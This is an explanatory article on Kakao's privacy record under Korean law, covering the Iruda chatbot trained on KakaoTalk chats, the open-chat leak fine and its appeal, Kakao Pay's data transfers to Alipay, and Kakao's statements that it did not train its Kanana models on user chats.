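# Kakao's personal data record and the question of AI training on KakaoTalk conversations

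## KakaoTalk, Korean privacy law and the first AI trained on KakaoTalk chats

Kakao is a South Korean internet company that runs the messaging app KakaoTalk. The app came out in March 2010, took about 90 percent of the Korean market, and has since added payments, banking, taxi rides, games and shopping. The group had revenue of 8.1 trillion won (roughly 6 billion dollars) in 2025. Shareholders vote on 17 December 2026 on a plan to split Kakao in two from January 2027, which would put KakaoTalk and the AI business in a company named Kakao AI.

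KakaoTalk has open chat rooms, which people can join under a nickname without being contacts of the other members. In May 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the Korean privacy regulator, fined Kakao about 15.1 billion won over a leak of open-chat users' data. Kakao uses the name Kanana for its own AI models and for services built on them, including a separate app and features inside KakaoTalk. One of these features, added in October 2025, summarises rooms that have at least five unread messages from the past 24 hours, according to Financial News' *AI Now Summarizes Even Unread Messages... KakaoTalk Introduces 'AI Summary'* (2025). With an AI reading chats, users wanted to know whether their chats were also being used to train it, or to train the models of partners such as OpenAI.

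### What Kakao holds of a chat

The English text of Kakao's privacy policy, in a version from the years of COVID-19 vaccine bookings, contains little about ordinary chats. Kakao lists the email address, nickname, profile picture, friends list, contacts and history of service use among the data it collects for an account. Message text is not on that list, although sending messages between friends is one of the stated purposes. Kakao promises encrypted channels for data in transit and encrypted storage for "important information, including passwords", but the policy does not make clear whether stored chat messages count as important. Kakao gives retention periods for some specific items, such as three years for voice recordings that someone has reported in an open-chat voice room. It gives none for ordinary chats, so only the general rule applies, under which Kakao destroys data once they have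 served their purpose.

Messages pass through Kakao's servers, and in 2014 investigators expected to find them there. That May, a Seoul judge issued a warrant for ten days of one suspect's KakaoTalk conversations, photos and videos, with Kakao's headquarters among the places to search, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *2016모587 준항고인용결정에대한재항고*, which dismissed a prosecutor's appeal. Meanwhile, a government crackdown on online rumours was driving Koreans to foreign messengers. Lee Sirgoo, then head of the company, apologised for its handling of privacy and promised that from 2015 it would delete messages from its servers once the recipients had read them, AP reported. That promise is twelve years old and is weak evidence of Kakao's practice today. Kakao's *Transparency* page says the company has refused to cooperate with wiretapping of KakaoTalk since October 2016 but still answers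 search warrants that meet the legal requirements, so investigators may obtain any text on the servers at the time.

Kakao, then named Daum Kakao, introduced secret chat for one-to-one conversations in a 2014 press release, *Secret Chat Mode and Decline Invites Feature Now Available*. The mode uses end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone scrambles the message and only the users' own devices have the key to unscramble it. Kakao states that nobody can read such a conversation from the information on its servers alone.

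For ordinary chats, users have to rely on Kakao's statement in its *Safety Report/Enforcement* that it does not view messages except those that users report. Reviewers and an automated system screen the reported messages, and Kakao restricted about 139,000 accounts in general chat in the first half of 2026. Kakao lacks the key to secret chats, so an AI model on its servers could not read one unless a phone first sent it the decrypted text. In ordinary chats, the limits on such a model come from Kakao's own policies and the law.

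### What the law requires

That law is the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), or PIPA. Under Article 2, personal information includes obvious identifiers such as a name, a resident registration number or a picture. It also includes information that doesn't identify anyone by itself but could easily be combined with other information to do so. Whether the combination is easy depends on the time, cost and technology required, and on how likely someone is to be able to get the other information. Suppose an open-chat member goes by "Hiker72" and has an internal ID that is meaningless to outsiders. If a stranger can easily match that ID to a phone number, the ID is personal information. Kakao and the PIPC disputed this kind of link after the open-chat leak. Pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed or replaced the identifying parts, are still personal information because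 whoever holds the missing parts can put them back.

Article 3 requires a company to manage personal information safely, with more care where the risk to people is greater. After a leak, the company must also tell the people affected and report to the PIPC. A company that breaks the rules can face a fine (*gwajinggeum*), which the PIPC sets in relation to revenue, and a smaller administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) for failings such as not reporting a leak.

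Both duties became stricter on 11 September 2026 through amendments summarised in the law firm Hwawoo's *기타정책동향* ("Other policy trends"). A company must now notify people when it learns that a leak is possible, rather than only when it confirms one. The maximum fine rose from 3 to 10 percent of total revenue for the gravest cases, such as harm to at least ten million people, or intentional or grossly negligent violations repeated within three years. If the PIPC based the fine on the Kakao group's whole 2025 revenue, the maximum would be around 810 billion won, more than fifty times the 2024 fine.

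Article 3 also bars a company from using personal information beyond the purpose it was processed for. PIPA distinguishes two ways of handing data to another firm. In entrustment, the recipient is a contractor working for the sender, and Kakao says it supervises such vendors. In third-party provision, the recipient uses the data for its own ends, as when someone logs in to an outside shop with a Kakao account, and Kakao says it asks for the user's consent first. An AI company that summarises a text on Kakao's behalf and keeps nothing looks like a contractor, but it would be hard to call it one if it kept the text to improve its own models.

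Hwang (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* ("AI training with personal information: is consent always necessary?"), argues that many Korean companies wrongly assume they need users' consent to train AI on what those users type. Hwang Hye-jin is a lawyer who advises companies on such questions, which may influence her view, but her column sets out the legal routes clearly.

One is "additional use" under Article 15(3), for purposes reasonably related to the one for which the company collected the data. The company must weigh how close the new use is to the old, whether people could have expected it, whether it unfairly harms their interests, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. If the use is ongoing, the company must publish its criteria in its privacy policy. In guidance issued in 2026, the PIPC gave the example of a company that uses people's conversations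 with its AI service to improve that service's answers. As Hwang reads it, the company can strengthen its case by telling users plainly, letting them opt out, and filtering out details such as registration and account numbers.

Article 28-2 also lets a company process pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent. PIPA counts technological development as research, so Hwang thinks AI development can qualify. The research does not have to relate to the purpose the data was collected for, so a company could use the data to build an entirely new service. The company must keep the re-identifying information separate, restrict access to it and log its processing.

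A further exception, written for AI, takes effect on 9 March 2027. It will let companies train AI on personal information lawfully collected for another purpose, without pseudonymising it, if pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough. The PIPC must approve each case. The project must serve a public or social benefit or protect someone's interests, and the risk of unfair harm must be markedly low.

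None of this settles the matter for KakaoTalk. The PIPC's example concerns people who are talking to an AI. Someone who writes to a sister on KakaoTalk gives Kakao the message to deliver, and would hardly expect it to be used for AI training. The sister, whose replies would also be used, has even less reason to expect it. Additional use seems a poor justification for training on ordinary chats, and research a more plausible one. Kakao's privacy policy reserves the right to both in general terms, covering related uses without consent and research on pseudonymised data. Users can see from this what Kakao might try to justify, but not whether it has used chats in either way.

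### One message, three uses

In February 2026, rumours spread that anyone who had not refused KakaoTalk's new terms by the 11th would have all their personal information stolen (Financial News, *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data*, 2026). That fear is too broad to check, so it helps to follow a single message, such as a woman asking her brother, "Mum's operation is on Tuesday, can you lend me 300,000 won?"

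If Kakao trained a model on the message, it would be one of many in a dataset used to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it answers. The woman's words would then have some effect, usually a tiny one, on what the model tells strangers. Deleting the original message would not undo that. Models also sometimes repeat pieces of their training text word for word, which is a problem if those pieces include a name or an account number.

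Using a model to answer a request does not change the model. Suppose the brother gets off a plane, finds forty unread messages and taps "Chat Summary", a button that Kakao added to individual chatrooms in July (Kakao, 2026). An already trained model processes the messages and produces a line about the operation and the loan. He may still want to know where the model runs, who operates it and whether anyone keeps a copy of the messages. If the model runs on his phone (on-device AI), most of that worry goes away. If it runs on a server, a stored copy could later become training data, so a promise about summaries gives him little protection unless it also covers storage.

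Even without a chatbot, a company that read the message could infer that the woman is short of money and show her an advertisement for a loan. Kakao says it bases personalised advertising on behavioural data, and gives website visits, app use, purchases and searches as examples. The list doesn't mention message text, but it ends in "etc." Kakao uses behavioural data and demographic characteristics to estimate users' age group, gender, region and interests. It says that it collects no sensitive information for this purpose, shows no personalised advertisements to children under 14 and lets users switch them off.

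### Iruda

Korea already had a chatbot trained on private KakaoTalk conversations, which Kakao had not supplied. Scatter Lab, a startup with no connection to Kakao, ran two apps called Textat and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love uploaded their KakaoTalk conversations with a partner or a crush, and the app analysed them and gave dating advice. KakaoTalk lets people export their chats, so one person could upload a conversation without a leak, help from Kakao or the other person's involvement.

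On 23 December 2020 Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot for Facebook users. By early January it had more than 320,000 users, 85 percent of them teenagers, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. People who had used Science of Love then learned that Iruda had been trained on their KakaoTalk chats. Choi relayed reports that real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names had appeared unaltered in Iruda's replies. Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically about the new use, but maintained that it had de-identified all the training data.

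The PIPC found otherwise in a decision announced on 28 April 2021, after an investigation of about 100 days. Jo reported the decision for Asia Economy in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had trained the model on some 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It had also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database, from which Iruda picked its replies. Because each reply was a sentence that a real woman had once typed to somebody, private details could surface without the model having memorised anything. Iruda is therefore good evidence of what careless handling of chats leads to, but much weaker evidence of how often a modern generative model would leak them.

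Scatter Lab separately exposed KakaoTalk sentences on GitHub, a site where developers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, it kept 1,431 of them there alongside AI models. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 place names down to the neighbourhood.

The PIPC found eight violations. Scatter Lab had taken data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of members who had left. It had also relied on the mention of "new service development" in both apps' privacy policies. In its most far-reaching finding, the PIPC held that users who logged in under such a policy had not given consent to using their data for a chatbot, because nobody could have foreseen Iruda from those words. Kakao's own policy also lists the development of new services as a purpose. On the PIPC's reasoning,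 that phrase alone would not entitle Kakao to train on chats.

The PIPC imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, 103.3 million won in total, and issued corrective orders. This was its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. The total was small, about 172 won for each user whose chats went into the model.

On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of users who had sued Scatter Lab. The court found that the company had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. It rejected the arguments that Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research and so exempt from consent. Damages ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won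 (about 290 dollars) a person, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee (2025) in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal.

The research defence matters beyond this case because Hwang recommends the same route to companies that want to build new services from user data. The Scatter Lab case is a weak test of that defence because the company left names and phone numbers in the text. A higher court could uphold the damages on that ground alone, without deciding whether a company may build a commercial chatbot on chats that it has pseudonymised properly.

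## The open-chat leak, the 2024 fine and the 2026 court ruling

The open-chat case concerns KakaoTalk's own systems, whereas Scatter Lab's chats came from users who had uploaded them. In March 2023 Korean media reported that personal information about members of open chat rooms was on sale. Sellers on a website for online marketing programs were offering to extract the real names and phone numbers of the people in a room, according to 매일경제's *Kakao slapped with record $11 mn privacy commission fine*. Kakao had promoted open chat as anonymous, and many people join such rooms to hide their identity from the other members. The PIPC opened an investigation that month and announced its findings on 23 May 2024.

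### From a nickname to a phone number

KakaoTalk identifies each account by a member serial number. Kakao used the same number for a person's ordinary and open chats, according to CyberInsider's *Kakao messenger app fined $11.5 million for privacy violations*. Each member of an open chat room also has a temporary ID for that room. Kakao made this ID by linking the serial number with information about the room, and did not encrypt it, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Fined 15.1 Billion KRW for Personal Information Leak*.

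Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Hiker72's account has the serial number 48213 and her temporary ID in room 900 is 900-48213. Anyone who sees that ID and knows how Kakao builds it also has her serial number. The real IDs were probably less obvious, since Kakao says it had always disguised them, but the attackers still extracted the serial numbers.

A serial number alone is useless to a telemarketer, so the attackers also used KakaoTalk's add-friend function, which can find an account from a phone number. They used illegal programs to collect serial numbers and other account information through this function. They very likely then had two lists, one linking serial numbers to rooms and nicknames, and the other linking serial numbers to phone numbers and profile names. By matching serial numbers across the lists, they could link phone numbers to nicknames. They sold the combined files on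 Telegram and similar platforms.

The matching worked because Kakao gave each user the same serial number in both kinds of chat. If Hiker72 had had an unrelated number for open chat, the two lists would have had nothing in common to match. Encrypting the temporary IDs would have made the shared number harder to reach, but anyone who got past the encryption could still have used it.

In August 2020 Kakao began to encrypt temporary IDs, but some existing rooms kept the old ones. According to CyberInsider, an attacker could also decrypt an encrypted ID by entering it into an open chat room's bulletin board. The Asia Business Daily places this fault in the older rooms, where Kakao failed to apply the encryption properly to posts made with encrypted IDs, but CyberInsider doesn't limit it to those rooms. If newer rooms had the same fault, the August 2020 change protected their members much less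 than Kakao intended.

Before the leak came to light, people in developer communities had described ways to misuse KakaoTalk's programming interfaces (which let software exchange data with the service) and to extract user information by analysing how the app transmits data. The PIPC found that Kakao had failed to check properly whether these methods could lead to a leak. Kakao replied that it constantly monitors outside communities and social networks and has a task force that inspects security issues (김, 2024, *Kakao fined $11.1 million for 2023 data breach*).

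### How many people

The PIPC confirmed that information about 696 open-chat users had appeared on a particular website. From log analysis, it also found that the attackers had accessed at least 65,719 records. The Korea Times' *Kakao fined record $11 mil. for leak* (2024) gives the second figure as 65,710 users, not records. The difference of nine is trivial, but the unit may matter, because someone in three rooms could account for three records.

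Both figures are minimums. The 696 are only the people whose data the PIPC saw posted, and the larger figure covers only the access it could trace in the logs. Sellers on Telegram and elsewhere offered user information to customers who named an open chat room, which suggests that they could produce new files on demand. The PIPC concluded that a significant amount of information had leaked and left the exact scale to a police investigation then under way.

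### The sanctions and Kakao's defence

The PIPC fined Kakao 15.14196 billion won (about 11 million dollars) for failing to keep users' data safe. It added an administrative fine of 7.8 million won (less than 6,000 dollars) for safety failings and for not reporting the leak or notifying users, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Files Administrative Lawsuit Over 15.1 Billion KRW Fine*. It also ordered Kakao to notify the affected users and decided to publish the result on its website.

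Kakao rejected the decision the same day. It argued mainly that member serial numbers and temporary IDs are just strings of digits that contain no personal information and can't identify anyone. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission* reported the response of Choi Jang-hyuk, the PIPC's vice chairman, at a briefing on 5 June. He said that information is personal if combining it with outside information is enough to identify someone, and that defining it too narrowly could leave people without adequate protection.

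Choi also said that the concept of personal information was changing, which gives Kakao some reason to complain that the PIPC judged it by a moving standard. He maintained, however, that the PIPC had applied the same law and principles as in similar cases, and PIPA's definition does cover information that others can easily combine. Kakao's best reply is probably that combining the information wasn't easy, since the attackers needed illegal programs. But sellers were advertising the service on a marketing website, so by 2023 it can't have been very difficult or expensive for them.

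By Kakao's reasoning in this dispute, a company that trained AI on chat logs labelled with serial numbers instead of names could argue that the labels were not personal information. The argument would be weak for Kakao's own use of the logs, because Kakao can look up the account behind each number. It would be stronger for a partner that received the logs but couldn't look up the numbers, although the messages themselves might still identify people.

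Kakao also argued that the law does not require companies to encrypt serial numbers they generate themselves, so leaving them unencrypted could not be a violation. In the Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Refutes 15.1 Billion Won Fine for 'Information Leak'*, Kakao said it had obfuscated temporary IDs since open chat launched and had only applied stronger encryption to rooms opened after August 2020. Obfuscated data is hard to read, but generally only until someone works out the method.

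The PIPC fined Kakao for breaching the broader duty to keep personal information safe. Kakao may be right that no rule specifically required encryption here, but that would not be enough to clear it. A company can breach the broader duty by leaving a known weakness in place, whether or not it must always encrypt that kind of data. Kakao's encryption argument therefore depends heavily on the previous one, because if the numbers were personal information, Kakao had to protect them somehow.

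Kakao said that the names and phone numbers had not leaked from the company. It said the attackers had collected them illegally on their own, and it thought the PIPC should disregard them when judging Kakao's conduct. This is partly persuasive, since an attacker might get phone numbers without Kakao, by using an old marketing list or trying every possible number. But the attackers used a KakaoTalk function to connect phone numbers to accounts, and a Kakao serial number to connect the accounts to open chat rooms. Without those two links, they would have had separate lists of phone numbers and nicknames.

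Kakao had a stronger case when it denied keeping the incident quiet. It said it went to the police as soon as it learned of the problem, and also reported it to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the Ministry of Science and ICT. On 13 March 2023 it posted a notice to all users in KakaoTalk's announcements. The PIPC replied that it had received no leak report itself and that Kakao had never notified the 696 users individually.

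These accounts are compatible. Kakao told several authorities, but not the one that enforces PIPA, and it gave users a general warning without telling any of them that their own details were on a website. A general notice is a poor substitute because most users would have had no reason to think it concerned them. Kakao explained that it did not consider the incident a violation of PIPA.

That explanation would be harder to defend now that the duty to notify covers possible leaks. According to Hwawoo, amendments to a separate law on information networks, in force since 1 October 2026, also require companies to report an intrusion within 24 hours of learning of it.

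### Why Kakao paid more per record than Golfzon

Kakao's fine comes to about 233,000 won for each of about 65,000 records. The largest previous fine for a Korean company was the 7.54 billion won the PIPC imposed on Golfzon, a screen-golf business that had leaked the names and phone numbers of about 2.21 million people. That is about 3,400 won a person, so Kakao's fine per record was almost seventy times as large, for a leak of similar information. LG Uplus, a telecoms company, was fined 6.8 billion won over about 300,000 customer records, or roughly 23,000 won each.

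The size of the fine reflected revenue, though, rather than the number of victims. Choi explained that KakaoTalk is free to use but that the revenue connected with it was high. A company with a large business can therefore pay far more than a smaller one for exposing far fewer people. The comparison also depends on a count that the PIPC itself described as a minimum. If the attackers had accessed a million records, the fine would come to about 15,000 won per record, less than in the LG Uplus case.

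The fine was less than 0.2 percent of the Kakao group's 2025 revenue, so the worries of some in the industry that such a large fine would restrain business look exaggerated for a company of Kakao's size. The PIPC (2025) separately fined the group's payments company, Kakao Pay, 5.97 billion won over transfers of data abroad.

Kakao's fine is no longer the domestic record. In July 2026 the PIPC (2026) fined KT, another telecoms company, 53.979 billion won. The PIPC's *What's New* page also lists a 2026 fine of 624.681 billion won on the online retailer Coupang, about 41 times Kakao's. The amendments that raised the maximum fine in September also make the chief executive ultimately responsible for a company's handling of personal information.

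### In court

Kakao sued in November 2024, twenty months after the first reports of the sale, to overturn the fine and the corrective orders. The Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao had not yet complied with the PIPC's order to notify the users whose details were in the files.

The Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the case on 15 January 2026. It announced the outcome from the bench and ordered Kakao to pay the costs, according to Lee (2026) in *Kakao setback as South Korean court backs PIPC over KakaoTalk open-chat breach*.

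The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'* gives the court's reasons. The sellers had put together a database that combined mobile phone numbers and profile names with the names of the open chat rooms people had joined and the profiles they used there. The court held that the disclosure and online sale of this database was a leak of personal information, and that Kakao had broken the law by not reporting it or notifying users. Kakao wanted each number considered alone, but the court judged the numbers by what the attackers had made of them. The court's description of the database does not mention message text, so the case is evidence of how well Kakao protected people's identities but little evidence of what it does with their conversations.

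On 5 August 2020, Kakao began encrypting temporary IDs, but only in new rooms. In ruling on the safeguards, the court inferred from this that Kakao had recognised the security risk or the possibility of a leak, or at least should have, but took no further corrective action. The court also found the size of the fine appropriate under the calculation standards.

The court did not have to decide whether Kakao knew of the weakness, only whether it should have known. Besides the encryption upgrade, there was evidence that people in developer communities had described methods of attack, and that the older rooms stayed open for more than two years after Kakao had a better system. Kakao could fairly object that companies often strengthen their security without knowing of a particular hole, and that treating an upgrade as an admission may discourage upgrades. That objection would be stronger if the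 upgrade had been the only evidence.

Kakao filed a notice of appeal on 20 January, five days after the judgment (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's Kakao appeals court loss in KakaoTalk open-chat privacy case*). The Seoul High Court began hearing the appeal on 3 September. Kakao argued that no personal information had leaked from its systems, because the attackers had created the identifying information by combining separate identifiers outside its control. It also challenged the finding that its safeguards were inadequate. The PIPC answered that information can count as leaked regardless of the technical means outsiders used to obtain it (Lee, 2026, *Kakao takes 'no leak' argument to South Korea's high court*).

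Taken literally, the PIPC's position could make a company responsible for a file that someone had assembled mostly from other sources. The High Court could rule against Kakao without accepting all of that position. It could hold more narrowly that the serial number was itself personal information, because it connected an open-chat nickname to an ordinary account. If the court instead agreed with Kakao that no personal information had leaked, the finding that Kakao should have notified users would probably be overturned along with the fine.

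No High Court ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The January judgment in the PIPC's favour is the latest decision, but it is not final.

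## User data in models built by Alipay, Kakao and OpenAI

Kakao Pay, the group's payments company, deliberately sent its users' data to Alipay, a payments business tied to China's Ant Group, and Alipay used the data to build a model. In the open-chat case, by contrast, outsiders took data that Kakao had meant to keep private. An Alipay affiliate was Kakao Pay's second-largest shareholder, with a stake of more than 32 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao Pay handed over 40 mil. users' data to Alipay without consent* (2024).

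### A score for Apple

Kakao Pay users can link the service to their Apple account and pay with it in the App Store. Apple commissioned Alipay to develop a model that estimates whether a customer will have enough money to cover all their purchases. The model gives each customer an NSF ("non-sufficient funds") score. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases one at a time or together, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

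Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay three batches of data on about 16 million users, extracted in the way Alipay had requested. The PIPC counted 24 types of data in them. Some, such as a hashed customer number, a phone number and an email address, identified the user. (Hashing uses a formula to turn a number or name into a fixed string of characters.) Others, including the date the user joined, the account balance, and the number of top-ups, payments and transfers in the past seven days, gave some indication of whether the user was likely to run short of money.

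Once the model was ready, Kakao Pay sent data every day from 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024. Alipay used the data to calculate scores and keep updating the model. The daily transfers covered about 40 million people, in a country of about 52 million. *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* (Kang, 2026) puts the total since 2018 at 54.2 billion pieces of information, or roughly 1,350 per person.

Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on all its users, including those on Android, although Apple had no need to score people who weren't paying through Apple. Less than 20 percent of the users had Apple devices. Kakao Pay was also the only Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts that had its scores calculated through Alipay's system. Its competitors evidently managed without this arrangement, which makes it harder to argue that the transfers were necessary.

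On 22 January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about 4.2 million dollars) for sending the data abroad without users' consent. The fine was about 148 won per person, less than Scatter Lab paid per person over Iruda. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of 'Personal Information'*, Jeon Seung-jae, who headed the PIPC's investigation team, said the data had gone only to Alipay and Apple, which both had some control over it. He also said that Kakao Pay had transferred data on a large scale without enough review or supervision.

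Apple was fined 2.4 billion won, plus an administrative fine of 2.2 million won, for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data. Its privacy policy named another payment contractor but not Alipay.

The PIPC also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Deleting only the data would have let Alipay keep what the model had learned from them. For people worried about AI training, this order is probably the most important part of the decision, since it shows that the PIPC is willing to act against a model as well as the data used to build it.

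### Whose contractor was Alipay?

Kakao Pay sued, but the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the sanctions on 11 June 2026. Users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data for identification, authentication and billing, but the court held that this was not specific and clear consent to the transfer or the scoring (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The court also objected that Kakao Pay had sent data on people who did not use Apple's services, and found that the scoring had in effect taken away users' control over their information. The PIPC had reasoned similarly about Iruda, holding that people who accepted "new service development" had not agreed to their data being used for a chatbot.

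Kakao Pay also argued that Alipay was merely its contractor. That would have made the transfer entrustment, which does not require the consent needed for third-party provision. The court found that Alipay was working for Apple, so Kakao Pay had provided the data to Apple by sending it to Alipay. Apple was an overseas third party with its own use for the score.

Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, according to *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소* ("Kakao Pay appeals, calling the transfer to Alipay entrustment") (손, 2026). The company maintains that the data remained its own, that Alipay handled them as a contractor, and that the transfer was essential to the work. It also points out that it sent the necessary data in hashed form.

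Hashing is a weak defence. The same phone number normally produces the same string, so Alipay could follow one person from day to day without knowing the number. Korean mobile numbers also have only eight digits after the 010 prefix, so a computer can hash all 100 million of them and look for a match unless the sender has mixed in a secret value. The contractor argument is stronger, because companies often hire specialists to detect fraud or assess risk, but it doesn't easily explain why Android users were included.

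The ruling probably has a narrower effect than people in the fintech industry fear. They worry that it could turn much ordinary outsourcing into third-party provision, especially where an outside firm runs its own algorithm for fraud detection, credit scoring or AI. The reported reasons concern whom Alipay worked for and what Apple did with the result. A firm that Kakao Pay hired to score customers for Kakao Pay's own use would be in a different position. One executive concluded more modestly that contracts must stop overseas partners from using the data to develop their own platforms.

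Financial regulators pursued the same transfers under a different law, the Credit Information Act. In February 2026 they ordered Kakao Pay to pay about 13 billion won, more than twice the PIPC's fine (Lee, 2026, *KakaoPay hit with fresh $8.9m penalty in South Korea*). The penalty came with an institutional warning, which can count against a company when it applies for new business licences (비즈한국, *Kakao Pay Hits First Annual Profit Only to Face Severe Regulatory Sanctions*). Police were also investigating in July 2026, at the financial supervisor's request. Two business professors quoted by Kang complained that overlapping laws burden companies too heavily, which is a fair point about the number of proceedings but doesn't bear on whether users had consented.

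The case is only a partial guide to KakaoTalk. Kakao Pay is a separate company from Kakao, and it sent Alipay balances and payment counts, not conversations. Alipay's model turned that data into a score, but a language model trained on chats might repeat some of their text to strangers. The legal reasoning is easier to apply, because if agreeing to billing does not cover a scoring model, users who agree to have their messages delivered are unlikely to have agreed to language model training.

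### What the PIPC approved for the Kanana app

Kakao's Kanana app was an assistant that remembered key information from earlier conversations and used it to tailor its answers. It ran mainly on Kakao's own language model, with OpenAI's models as a supplement. Kakao applied to the PIPC for a preliminary adequacy review in December 2024, before launching the app, and the PIPC issued its assessment on 12 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission's assessment of Kakao Corp.'s artificial intelligence service Kanana*.

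In such a review, a company consults the regulator while it is still developing a service, and the two look for privacy risks and possible violations that the company can fix before launch. The PIPC approved the Kanana app on condition that Kakao put certain safeguards in place, according to MLex's *South Korean PIPC approves Kakao's AI agent messenger service with privacy safeguards* (2025). The approval is good evidence of what Kakao agreed to do, but not of what it did afterwards, because the app had no users yet. The PIPC said it would inspect the safeguards after the launch.

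The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI* reports that Kakao would store conversations on its own separate servers, and that OpenAI would not store them and could not use them for training. MLex describes the exchange of data between the companies as transient, meaning that text would pass through OpenAI's systems without staying there. Some text still had to reach OpenAI whenever one of its models wrote an answer.

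Kakao planned to use its own model to process the most sensitive conversations, those containing identifying details or an account or card number. It would encrypt any personal information in a conversation before OpenAI's models processed it. A language model can't interpret properly encrypted text, so an encrypted account number would probably have been something like a blank to OpenAI's model.

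This protection depends on recognising what is personal. Software can spot an account number fairly easily, but a user might type, "Remind me to send 300,000 won to my brother before Mum's operation on Tuesday." That sentence contains no account number, so a filter that looked mainly for such numbers would let it through, even though it reveals something about the mother's health and the brother's finances.

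Kakao also promised that a separate AI model would block attempts to extract other people's personal information from the app and screen answers for details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Its chief privacy officer would run a system for managing these risks and report regularly to the board.

The PIPC allowed Kakao to train its own model on conversations in the Kanana app, subject to the user's choice, but the Asia Business Daily describes that choice inconsistently. It calls the condition an "opt-out", which normally means that a company trains on the data unless the user objects, so users who never open the settings are included. It also writes that Kakao needed separate consent, which would mean no training unless the user agreed. The newspaper adds that users who did not want their data used could choose not to consent, so a separate request that users could refuse seems more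 likely.

Either way, the permission applied to what people typed in the Kanana app. It gave Kakao no approval to train on ordinary KakaoTalk chats.

### What Kakao has published about its training data

Kakao has written about training its Kanana models in more detail than about most of its other uses of data. Developers usually pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

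*Kanana* (Bak, Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of models from Kakao's Kanana team, which the team pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text was English and Korean web pages, academic writing, code, encyclopedic documents and instruction data. The team state that all of it came from public sources and that it did "not include data from Kakao's products or services". They also anonymised personally identifiable information in the web pages, which is sensible even with public text because websites can contain people's phone numbers and addresses.

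For post-training, the team collected about 1.2 million examples, of which 492,000 concerned code and 260,000 mathematics. Another 120,000 were general chat, the category in which real conversations would be most useful. The prompts came from public datasets and "human contributors". Bak and colleagues do not identify those contributors, and their statement excluding Kakao's products appears only in their account of pre-training. They also made an in-house dataset to teach a model to use software tools in corporate settings, but do not explain where its contents came from. None of this is evidence that Kakao used private chats. The term "human contributors" would fit people paid to write prompts, who are a common source of such data.

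The paper dates from February 2025, three months before the Kanana app launched, so the models it describes can't have learned from conversations in the app. Kakao's statements about the next generation, Kanana-2, are more useful on that point and broader. In *kanana-2-30b-a3b-thinking*, the published description of one of the larger models, Kakao states that it used no Kakao user data in pre-training or post-training. Kakao's *kanana-2-3b-instruct*, published with the smaller models in July 2026, contains the same statement.

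These descriptions do not list the data that Kakao did use or define "user data", so it is unclear, for example, whether Kakao counts pseudonymised chats as user data. Excluding them from the term would be strange, since they still come from users, but Kakao could clarify this in one sentence.

The assurance about the published models may not cover the models that process people's messages. Kakao's small language models run in Kanana in KakaoTalk and in the features that summarise chats and calls, according to Kakao (2026). But Kakao could train a published model further for a particular feature, and the assurance would not automatically extend to the adapted version.

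Outsiders have limited means of checking whether the Kanana models were trained on KakaoTalk chats. Anyone can download the published models and try to make them reproduce private messages. Recovering such messages would be strong evidence against Kakao, but a failed attempt would prove little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The main evidence that the chats were not used is therefore Kakao's own statement. It is specific, public and repeated for two generations of models, which makes it considerably better evidence than a general promise to respect privacy. A false statement would also be risky for Kakao because the PIPC has already sanctioned it.

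The assurance is compatible with the PIPC's permission to train on conversations in the Kanana app. Kakao may not have used the permission, or may have used it for a model it did not publish.

### ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk

ChatGPT for Kakao puts OpenAI's chatbot inside KakaoTalk, where people choose to talk to it. The Kanana app, by contrast, was a Kakao service that sometimes used OpenAI's models in the background. ChatGPT for Kakao was probably still running on 15 July 2026, when Kakao used the service's name as a tag on its announcement of a KakaoTalk update for PCs.

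A user's message to ChatGPT has to reach OpenAI's model before the model can answer. Having ChatGPT in KakaoTalk does not by itself send OpenAI the user's conversations with friends. But if a user copies a friend's message into ChatGPT to ask how to reply, OpenAI receives the friend's words too.

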